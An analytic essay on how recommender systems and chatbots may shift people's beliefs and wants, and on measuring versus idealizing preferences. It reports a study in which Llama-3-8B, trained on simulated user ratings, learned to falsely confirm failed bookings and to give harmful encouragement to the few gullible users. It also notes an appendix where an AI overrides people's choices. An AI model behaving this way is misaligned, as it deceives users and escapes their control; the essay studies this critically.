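A longer horizon gives a system time both to change people's tastes gradually and to make up for any score it loses in doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's case for a simple setting with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person can give higher average scores per step than the original person ever could, real-time scoring will favour the change once the horizon is long enough.

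A company that shortens its system's horizon to protect people's tastes may end up showing them more clickbait. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because the user's disillusionment comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

Since no horizon is safe, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, who hasn't yet seen any conspiracy theories and will use the system for at least three steps, and for Derek, who isn't yet a poet.

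| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
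| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | Whichever version of him the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version, each of which must like the result at least as well as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

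Two objectives leave both men alone, largely because they rarely let the AI influence anyone, so they would not get Diana off the couch either. The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but the formula was supposed to settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

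These are toy examples with scores the researchers chose. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often such cases would arise in real systems.

### Training on simulated users

The clearest demonstration that training can find such openings is a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

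Within a few rounds, the system learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the ticket-booking tool had failed, and to talk them out of the trip by asking, for instance, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Not every user rewards this behaviour, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy clients gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these clients from background information and gave them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly. A check on average behaviour could easily miss this. Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harm only a little. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

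Most of this is gaming the rating. The researchers had written each user's weaknesses into the simulation, and the model found them. The false booking confirmation changes what a user believes, and the remark about the weather may come closer to changing what a user wants. But no real person's preferences changed, and the model was far smaller than today's chatbots. The experiment shows what training on user feedback can teach a model when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do.

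### Changed opinions

There is solid evidence that chatbots can change people's political opinions when someone sets them up to do so. According to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, researchers had voters in the United States, Great Britain and Poland talk to such chatbots before elections. Some preferences moved by ten percentage points. The chatbots did this by making many factual claims, some of them false, so they mainly changed beliefs. A voter who switches candidate after hearing claims about the economy may still want the same things from a government.

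Some of these changes last. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) found that most of the shifts in people's attitudes after discussing kidney markets and free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot remained a week later. But influence doesn't work equally well in every direction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, conversations with GPT-4 made participants less confident in their political views, but the researchers found no evidence that it could strengthen those views when instructed to.

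A feed can change its users' political views without anyone instructing it to persuade them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy attitudes and views on current events. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, compared with 8.0%).

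Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had been using the algorithmic feed kept their opinions and went on following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently from other users.

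Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two sides. The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

One component of the index, how people rank policy priorities, is fairly close to a preference, and it shifted by 0.11 standard deviations. Others, such as views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, are closer to beliefs. The study also doesn't show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because readers whose opinions shifted would be more active. The shift may have been a side effect, in which case it would be influence but not preference manipulation.

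### Changed wants

Experiments on personal conversations with chatbots come closer to Nora's case. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

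| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used the same chatbot, so familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain the difference between the groups. But the groups already differed at the start, though the analysis adjusts for this, and the final results include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The answers also describe intentions, and nobody checked whether participants actually called family members less often.

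The shift may have an innocent explanation, which is that people tried AI and liked it. In shorter experiments by the same team, people who wanted a human listener but got an AI rated its emotional support more highly after five minutes than they had expected to. Contact with a human had a similar effect. People who had asked for an AI but got a human were more likely to choose a human next time than those who got the AI they had asked for. This looks more like acquiring a taste than like Bob's conversion. But in the month-long study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, but we would expect to see it if flattery contributes to the shift.

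Kirk and colleagues found that using relationship-seeking chatbots for a month raised people's intention to seek AI companionship. They found no such effect a month after a single conversation, so the change seems to require repeated use. The increase was largest for a moderately relationship-seeking version, which people also found most engaging. A company that picked the highest-rated version would therefore pick the one that most increased demand for such chatbots, even if nobody at the company intended this.

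After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were also about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI is conscious. Some of their new desire for companionship may come from that belief, but the study can't separate the two.

Two other studies report deeper changes. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes almost exactly what happened to Nora. The study includes a three-week trial in which one of the comparisons was daily life without AI. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in what people consider right and wrong.

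Still, the evidence that these systems change beliefs and opinions is stronger than the evidence that they change what people want. Election chatbots have large effects in several countries, and they persuade people with claims that researchers can check. The evidence on wants consists mostly of intentions that people state after a few weeks, and ordinary learning could explain much of it. Models have learned to manipulate during training without being instructed to, but so far only with simulated users.

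### Sour grapes

Philosophers worried about satisfied people with distorted preferences long before feeds existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A preference is adaptive in this sense when someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, without realizing that this is the reason. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training one's own desires.

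In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had accepted abuse, low wages or malnutrition as normal, and who voiced little discontent until they saw that their lives could be different. She concluded that a society can't judge its arrangements only by how satisfied people are with them, and proposed a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites similar arguments from feminist and critical race scholars, who refuse to take preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them.

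Adapting isn't always a mistake. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming has done well. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal can distinguish the good ones from the bad.

People's preferences can adapt even when nobody manipulates them. If Nora's sister stops answering the phone, Nora may decide that she never much liked those calls. Her ratings of the chatbot will then rise, just as they would if the chatbot had made her less patient with questions. A company that sees only the ratings can't tell whether it has improved its product or its users have lost an alternative.

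### Opera and conspiracy theories

Any rule against changing people's preferences has to allow for education, friendship and therapy. Suppose a man who finds opera silly comes to love it after a year of recommendations from a music service. His scores could look like Bob's, with an objection at first and enthusiasm later. Three things might distinguish his change from Bob's: whether the person endorsed it beforehand, whether he endorses it afterwards, and whether the method was transparent.

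Asking for endorsement beforehand protects Bob, who would have refused. It lets the music service proceed if the man asked for help in learning to like opera, but not if he would have refused. However, people would have turned down many of the tastes they now value. The man could instead consent to a kind of change without naming the result, by asking the service to surprise him. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent such wishes. They suggest extending it so that people can score both the AI's actions and changes in their own preferences.

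Endorsement afterwards doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both men are delighted. Bruckner's appeal to the person's own appraisal has the same problem. Asking each man to appraise how he changed, and not only the result, doesn't solve it, because the opera lover will say that he learned to hear more in the music and Bob will say that he did his research.

Openness does better. The service can announce that it will add one aria a week to see whether the man comes to like them, and the announcement doesn't undermine the attempt. If the recommender had told Bob that it was showing him these videos because believers watch for longer, he might have watched more sceptically. But the explanation has to come early, because once Bob is converted he may treat it as part of the cover-up.

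Requiring both consent beforehand and an open method allows opera by request and rules out Bob's conversion. It also rules out opera that nobody asked for, which is a real loss. But it still allows some people to be persuaded of what Bob believes. A man who asks a chatbot to show him what the government is hiding has consented, can see how it is persuading him and will probably be grateful. The marks test how a preference changed, not whether the beliefs behind it are true, so his case needs the standards of evidence that apply to misinformation.

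### What a company could measure

A company can't find out whether it has changed its users unless it knows what they were like before. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants were already on the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. Switching it off couldn't recover the opinions they had held before they first used it. A company would have to survey people when they sign up, before it recommends anything.

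People also change for other reasons, so the company needs a comparison group. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how someone's reward function develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. For a chatbot, doing nothing can mean that people have no chatbot, as in the trial of sycophantic AI. But a feed has to show something, and a chronological feed shapes people's tastes too.

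Both groups should answer the same questions, because asking can itself change a preference. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the odds were identical. If everyone answers the same questions, such effects should largely cancel out when the groups are compared. A difference between averages could still hide serious harm to a few people, like the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' model singled out.

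People may or may not welcome a measured change, so the company also has to ask them about it. It could show new users what happened to earlier ones: "After seven weeks on this feed, people follow more political activists and rank immigration higher. Do you want that?" None of these studies asked such a question. New users would answer it before the feed had shaped their tastes, so the feed couldn't improve its score by changing those tastes.

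The disadvantage is that newcomers may turn down anything unfamiliar. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* similarly warns that if developers reward an AI model for leaving people's views unchanged, the model may stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) measures how a chatbot shifts people's views on political questions and checks whether the shifts resemble those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens receive balanced information and discuss an issue before answering again. The benchmark uses real people's answers and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which political view is right. But a developer who adopts it has already judged that deliberation is a good way to change one's mind, and there are no deliberative polls about opera or Nora's phone calls.

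### When the two selves disagree

Better measurement can detect preference manipulation and prevent some of it. Comparison groups can show that a product changes what people want, and advance consent can stop changes that users would refuse. Both rely on the preferences people actually hold before the system has shaped them.

Asking people after the system has changed them can't repair the failure. Measurement also can't show whether to follow an earlier self who objects or a later self who is grateful, since both report real preferences. Always siding with the earlier self protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. Somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. A designer can do this without working out what an ideal Nora would want, for example by insisting on openness. But the company would have to ask Nora before the first conversation, while she still likes being questioned.

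## Where measuring actual preferences ends and idealizing them begins

A company that asks Nora what she wants before her first conversation, and follows her answer, has decided to give the newcomer's view more weight than the regular user's. Every repair by measurement involves a decision like this. Time limits favour what the nurse wants when planning, and hindsight feedback favours the shopper's later rating. A sceptic can fairly call this a form of idealization, because the designer starts with a view about when people judge well, looks for a real moment close to those conditions, and presents the answer people give then as a measurement.

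The sceptic is right that choosing the question and the moment is a value judgement, as it was in the nurse's case. But a designer who makes that choice doesn't control what the person will say. For example, the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o are some evidence against the expectation that reflection would favour blunter chatbots. A developer who asked what those users would want after ideal reflection could have kept improving the imagined users until they agreed with the developer.

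This reply assumes that people's choices and answers are evidence of what they want, but a result from AI theory casts doubt on that.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation and tries to work out what the person wants. They split the person into two parts. A reward function, R, scores actions by how much the person wants them. A "planner", p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, bias and weakness of will. Together they produce the behaviour, π:

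p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. It is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

Take the party guest, who eats potato chips whenever the bowl is beside him. At least four accounts of him fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does | What a helpful host would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating scores 1, leaving the chips scores 0 | Picks the higher score | Eats | Refill the bowl |
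| Eating scores −1, leaving the chips scores 0 | Picks the lower score | Eats | Remove the bowl |
| Both score 0 | Eats by reflex, whatever the scores | Eats | Nothing, since he doesn't care |
| Eating scores −0.5, leaving the chips scores 0 | Adds 1 to any food within reach, then picks the higher score | Eats | Remove the bowl |

A friend would probably favour the last account, in which the guest would rather not eat but finds nearby food hard to resist. The host could test it by moving the bowl across the room, where the friend would expect the guest to ignore the chips. But if he does ignore them, someone who thinks the guest is perfectly rational can reply that he likes chips only when they are close. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits everything the person does. Caution doesn't remove the danger either, because for any policy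 the observer adopts to help, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation of the guest has to reproduce his behaviour. The accounts on which he is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or acting by reflex add little to that. For example, "he wants whatever he does" takes only a few extra lines. The friend's account also has to include how strongly food tempts him, from what distance and on which days, so it is probably longer.

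Simplicity also barely distinguishes a sensible account from its opposite. Reversing all the scores and making the planner seek low ones adds only a line or two of code. The reversed account describes a father who cares for his children as a man who wants to harm them but keeps failing. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible accounts are more complex, but they don't prove it, so that claim is less secure.

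They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Observation can't supply these. People must already share some of them, because they often agree that someone has acted against their own interests.

### Whether asking people escapes the problem

Asking people what they want doesn't formally settle what they prefer, because answering a survey is also behavior, and the same four kinds of account can explain it. When the guest says "please take the bowl away", he may mean it, he may just be polite, or he may be asking for what he least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that how people assess their own values depends on the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Accepting the guest's account of what he wants is therefore another assumption.

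A survey designer, though, has to make only the fairly modest assumption that people who understand a question, and have no reason to mislead, mostly report what they want. The designer can make that assumption before seeing any answers, and it leaves open whether the guest will ask for more chips or fewer. By contrast, someone who assumes that eating chips is always weakness has already decided the answer.

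In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a full house stays in the hand. She may want the money and expect to win it because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. A friend could ask her afterwards, or watch what she does when she knows his cards, but both methods work only because the friend already assumes that she isn't sabotaging herself. Nobody who designs a feed or a chatbot seriously doubts this about users in general, so surveys are still useful despite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. But a company can't claim to have learned what people want from data alone, because it also needs a view about what counts as a mistake.

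### When a person's choices conflict

Economists have a related problem because they traditionally judge people's welfare by their choices, and the nurse chooses differently at breakfast and in the evening. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep judging welfare by choices without guessing at the wants behind them.

They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may sway a choice but that an outsider judging the person's welfare should ignore. Examples are the time of the decision, the order of the options and which one is the default. The criterion is then:

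x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available

"Never" covers every ancillary condition that the analyst counts as relevant. Suppose the nurse can stop watching at half past nine, midnight or three in the morning, and the company knows what she would choose from each set of options:

| Options | Choice at breakfast | Choice at nine in the evening |
|---|---|---|
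| 9:30 or midnight | 9:30 | Midnight |
| 9:30 or 3:00 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Midnight or 3:00 | Midnight | Midnight |
| All three | 9:30 | Midnight |

She never chooses to stop at three o'clock when she could stop earlier, so half past nine and midnight are both unambiguously better. A company could switch off the videos at midnight without overruling any of her choices. The criterion doesn't rank half past nine against midnight, because which one she chooses depends on the time of day.

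Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x. They also show that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without overruling a choice. But a single odd choice can remove a ranking. If the nurse once chose three o'clock over midnight while she had a fever, and the analyst counts that choice, the criterion no longer ranks switching off at midnight above switching off at three.

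An analyst can leave such choices out, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. Dropping choices made in confusion is fairly uncontroversial. Dropping everything the nurse chooses in the evening would mean relying only on what she chooses at breakfast, and Bernheim and Rangel say we can't tell from the pattern of choices whether that is right. Their method therefore shows how far a company can go using choices alone, and anyone who goes further has to give a reason that doesn't come from the choices.

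### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists go beyond measuring actual preferences. They treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on after reasoning correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this purifying preferences and object that it assumes a rational agent with consistent wishes, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those wishes.

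A cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. She may not be making a mistake, since she knows what both taste like and takes what appeals to her each day. An economist who tries to purify her preferences, by removing the effects of mistakes, will say that she really prefers one of them and that the display misleads her. But even with every error in her reasoning corrected, the customer may still be drawn to whatever is at the front, so there may be no hidden ranking for the economist to recover.

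Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An economist can hold the customer's choices to a standard of coherence without claiming that the customer has a coherent agent inside her.

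This makes purification more believable as psychology, but coherence alone doesn't give the economist an answer, because always taking cake and always taking fruit are both coherent. The cafeteria could tell the customer that the display sways her and ask which dish she would like to see first. Her answer would express an actual preference, and she could say that she doesn't care. The same method would work for a feed, whose users could choose in advance how it should order posts they find equally appealing.

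### From true preferences to extrapolated volition

Philosophers who idealize preferences often start from a premise that a survey designer could accept. The argument of Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, runs as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends in the end only on that person's own wants and preferences. Harsanyi calls this preference autonomy.
2. People sometimes want things that are bad for them.
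3. Given the first premise, this can only mean that what they are pursuing conflicts with their own preferences at a deeper level.
4. These deeper, "true" preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice.
5. Anyone who wants to benefit people should therefore satisfy their true preferences, even where their behaviour shows different ones.

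The fourth step introduces a hypothetical person, which the third doesn't always require. What the nurse does in the evening already conflicts with a preference she holds at breakfast. Harsanyi's later essay *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the case of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that won't work. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for the effective one. That is hard to dispute, mainly because Ron already wants to get well and his doctor has to add only a medical fact.

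Harsanyi admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, but when he discusses drug addiction, he relies on evidence that somebody could collect. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, Harsanyi accepts this as the addict's informed preference. He also accepts a decision to continue if the addict has thought about it just as carefully.

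Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The appeal of this test is clear in an example from Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), in which a thirsty man would no longer want the glass in front of him if he learned that it held poison.

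Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), turns the informed person into an adviser. His traveller, Lonnie, feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton argues in these steps:

1. What Lonnie wants may come from ignorance or confusion, so his wanting milk doesn't make it good for him.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and who makes no errors in reasoning.
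3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself is the wrong question. He already knows everything, for instance, so he has no use for more information, but Lonnie does.
4. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not the adviser's opinion, make the fluids good. Those facts also explain why the adviser would choose as he does.

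Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. Under his proposal, the AI would act where these wishes agree. This goes much further than giving Lonnie one fact about dehydration, because it means predicting the effects of changes that no one has ever undergone.

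### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why someone who bases a person's good on that person's desires should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. A flat battery in a watch matters only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving a person's desires makes sense only if some fact about what is good doesn't depend on them, in which case the person's good isn't ultimately based on desires.

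Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealization makes sure a person's desire is about the option as it really is, without assuming which desire is correct. If a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that the marriage would be miserable, she wants the marriage she imagines and, in one sense, not the one she would get. Sobel compares idealization to a careful ice cream test, in which the tasters clean their palates and try the flavours in different orders. The organizers can do this without deciding beforehand which flavour should win.

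It's a good reply, and the ice cream test also shows when idealization is unnecessary. Real people taste the ice cream with clean palates, so their verdicts are actual preferences. Researchers have to imagine a better-placed taster only if they can't put anyone in that position. They could give Lonnie the fact about dehydration in a minute, but they may be unable to show someone what a whole different life would be like.

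### An adviser who has lived every life

Sobel himself had raised that difficulty in 1994. Suppose Nora wants to know whether she would be better off confiding in a chatbot or in other people. Reading about both lives isn't enough, because she also needs to know what each would feel like to live. An ideal adviser would apparently have to live both.

If the adviser lives one life after another, the earlier ones change how the later ones feel. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced many first kisses can't find out what one would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But each memory then comes with the tastes of the person who formed it. Nora finds her sister tiring in the life where she grew used to instant agreement, but finds the chatbot empty in the life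 where she kept phoning her sister. The adviser has no obvious standard for weighing these verdicts. Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thought that the limitations that idealization removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, where the path a person takes affects what she comes to value. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati has two objections to the ideal adviser.

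One objection to idealizing preferences is that the idealized self's advice may lack authority for the actual person. Suppose a tactless woman would need far more empathy than she has to appreciate the hurt she causes. An idealized version of her has that empathy and wants her to be gentler. Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the woman may not care about this advice, just as a man who hates chocolate doesn't care what a chocolate-loving version of himself would order.

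Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different kind of person than appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

Several replies weaken these objections. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is puzzling, not that it is impossible, and that whether people would care about its advice is an empirical question. He adds that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything, but not to one who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about authority by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, her adviser's wish has some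 authority for her.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that lays out Sobel's argument and the published responses, suggests that Sobel demands too much, because an adviser can be useful without being infallible. One commenter adds that some lives may not be comparable, in which case an adviser is right not to rank them. Railton similarly accepts that if Lonnie-Plus finds several sets of wants equally good for Lonnie, then Lonnie has several equally good options.

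The post also objects that Sobel treats the adviser too much like a human being when he suggests it might despair at its choices or despise the limited person it advises. But the adviser can claim to speak for Nora because it is a version of her. If it shares none of her weaknesses, she has less reason to think it shares her values.

The replies work best for modest idealizations, where a person has a fixed goal and lacks a fact about how to reach it, like Ron with his medicine. They help least with ambitious ones, where the goal itself is in question. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with David, who is miserable in a foreign country and has a music festival near his flat. Would a fully informed David want him to go? If observers infer the answer from his present tastes, they will miss people who fall in love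 with music at their first concert. If they suppose that full information would turn him into a music lover, it isn't clear why this should matter to the David who feels nothing for music now. And if only the ideal David could know, the theory comes close to saying that music is good for David if the ideal David would think so.

A music service doesn't have to solve this. It can invite David to the festival and ask him the next day.

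### Four distances from an actual answer

The remedies differ in how far they move away from what people say under ordinary conditions. The table orders them by that distance.

| Remedy | Who gives the answer | What others can check | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask later | The same person | Whether the answer is stable and fits what the person then does | The person, by answering differently |
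| Inform, then ask | The same person, with new facts | Whether the facts are true, and whether other true facts change the answer | The person, and anyone with contrary evidence |
| Hold a deliberation, then ask | The participants | How far they moved compared with people who didn't take part | Participants, people left out, and critics of the briefing |
| Model an improved person | Nobody | Only changes that real people can also undergo | Mainly other modellers and philosophers |

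Asking people later requires the fewest new assumptions. The company has to defend its choice of delay, and it can publish the ratings it gets with other delays. If ratings of a chatbot fall after a day and then hold steady for a month, the exact delay hardly matters, but if they keep changing, the company has to explain why it chose that delay.

Informing people first gives the company more influence, because it chooses the facts. It can limit this influence by having people who disagree with it write a second briefing, then checking whether readers of the two briefings reach similar views. Railton notes that giving people information may also disturb the preferences one hoped to observe, much as a survey question can, and that the result may depend on the order in which people learn things. He thinks one could build up to a fully informed person through many small changes in belief if the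 order doesn't matter in the end, but he calls that condition "a big 'if'".

A company could partly test whether informed users have a stable preference by giving two random groups the same six facts about flattery in opposite orders, then asking which version of a chatbot they prefer. If 58% of one group and 57% of the other choose the blunt version, the order has made little difference to the overall result. If the figures are 58% and 41%, there is no single answer to what informed users want, and the company would have to justify the order it chose as well as the facts.

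### What deliberation changes

In deliberation, people receive information and also discuss it with others. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues ran an experiment called America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters from around the United States for a long weekend. They received briefing materials, discussed five major policy issues in small moderated groups, and questioned experts from different sides. Both the participants and a control group that stayed home answered the same questions before and after the event.

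Some views changed substantially. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some of their side's most ambitious spending proposals. People in each party also came to feel more warmly towards the other.

The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused these changes. But the weekend combined new facts, expert answers, polite company and personal contact with opponents, so the overall result doesn't show which of them mattered. The size of the shift also doesn't prove that the new views were better, since the election chatbots changed minds too, partly with false claims. The case for trusting the deliberators depends on how they changed their minds, which critics can examine by reading the briefing, checking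 who spoke and looking for pressure to conform.

Fishkin presents deliberative polls as a picture of what the public would think under good conditions. The final answers are the actual preferences of the people who attended, but for the rest of the country they are a forecast of an idealized preference, what people would think if they had been there. This forecast is better than most because organizers can test it by inviting a new random group. A voter who never attended can still reasonably say that nobody has asked for her considered opinion.

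Companies could use small deliberations to choose general rules for a chatbot or feed, such as how much a chatbot should flatter. They couldn't hold a deliberation for every reply, so at some point they would have to predict the results instead.

### Predicting an improved person

A preference can be predicted without being idealized. Meta's survey model predicts what real viewers would say about a video, and Meta can check the predictions by asking some of them. Predictions of informed answers could be checked the same way. Suppose a company briefs 1,000 random users about flattery and asks whether they prefer a blunt or a flattering version of a chatbot. It trains a model on 500 of their answers and tests it on the other 500. The model predicts that 61% of the second group will choose the blunt version, and 58% do (the figures are invented). The company now has some reason to trust the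 model's predictions for users it hasn't briefed. If one of those users objects to the prediction about her, the company can brief her and ask which version she prefers.

We can't directly test a prediction of what someone would prefer with perfect information, unlimited patience or the experience of every possible life, because there is no such person to ask. A developer could train a model on people who have learned one fact, then ten, then fifty, and extend the trend. Real answers would give each of those steps some support, but the final extrapolation would assume that the trend continues. Sobel and Rosati give reasons to doubt that assumption where learning more requires becoming someone else. Two developers with different ideas of perfect reasoning could build models that fit all the available answers equally well but disagree about what the ideal person would prefer, and no further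 survey would settle the disagreement.

Idealizing people's preferences also makes it harder for them to dispute the result. Consider the man who suspects his colleagues of spying on him. A model of what he would want if he were better informed would presumably predict that he'd prefer an honest chatbot. If he says he wouldn't, the developer can reply that a misinformed man would say exactly that. The reply may well be true, but the developer could give it even if the model were wrong. The man's disagreement can then no longer count as evidence against the model, even though the model is supposed to represent his preferences.

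In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe what this could lead to if an AI had more power than a feed or a chatbot. An AI that is confident about what a person wants, and calculates that the person's choices fall short of it, can score higher by overriding those choices. If the AI scores the nurse's ordinary evenings at 9 and her best possible evenings at 12, it loses 3 points each time it leaves her in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not yet account for self-determination, so nothing in it counts against the AI taking over.

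Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts could still be correct about what is good for someone, because a moral theory can be true even if nobody can measure what it describes. A doctor can give Ron the right medicine without simulating an idealized version of him. The problem arises when a company uses an unmeasurable preference as a training target and tells users that it is only giving them what they really want.

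When people's actual answers can't settle the question, a designer can often state the standard directly. A developer that penalizes a chatbot for confirming suspicions without evidence can say it considers this wrong, much as a platform can openly exclude hostile preferences or set rules for legitimate influence. The suspicious man and his colleagues can argue with a published rule. If the developer presents the rule as what he would want if he were wiser, his objections will seem to confirm that he lacks that wisdom.
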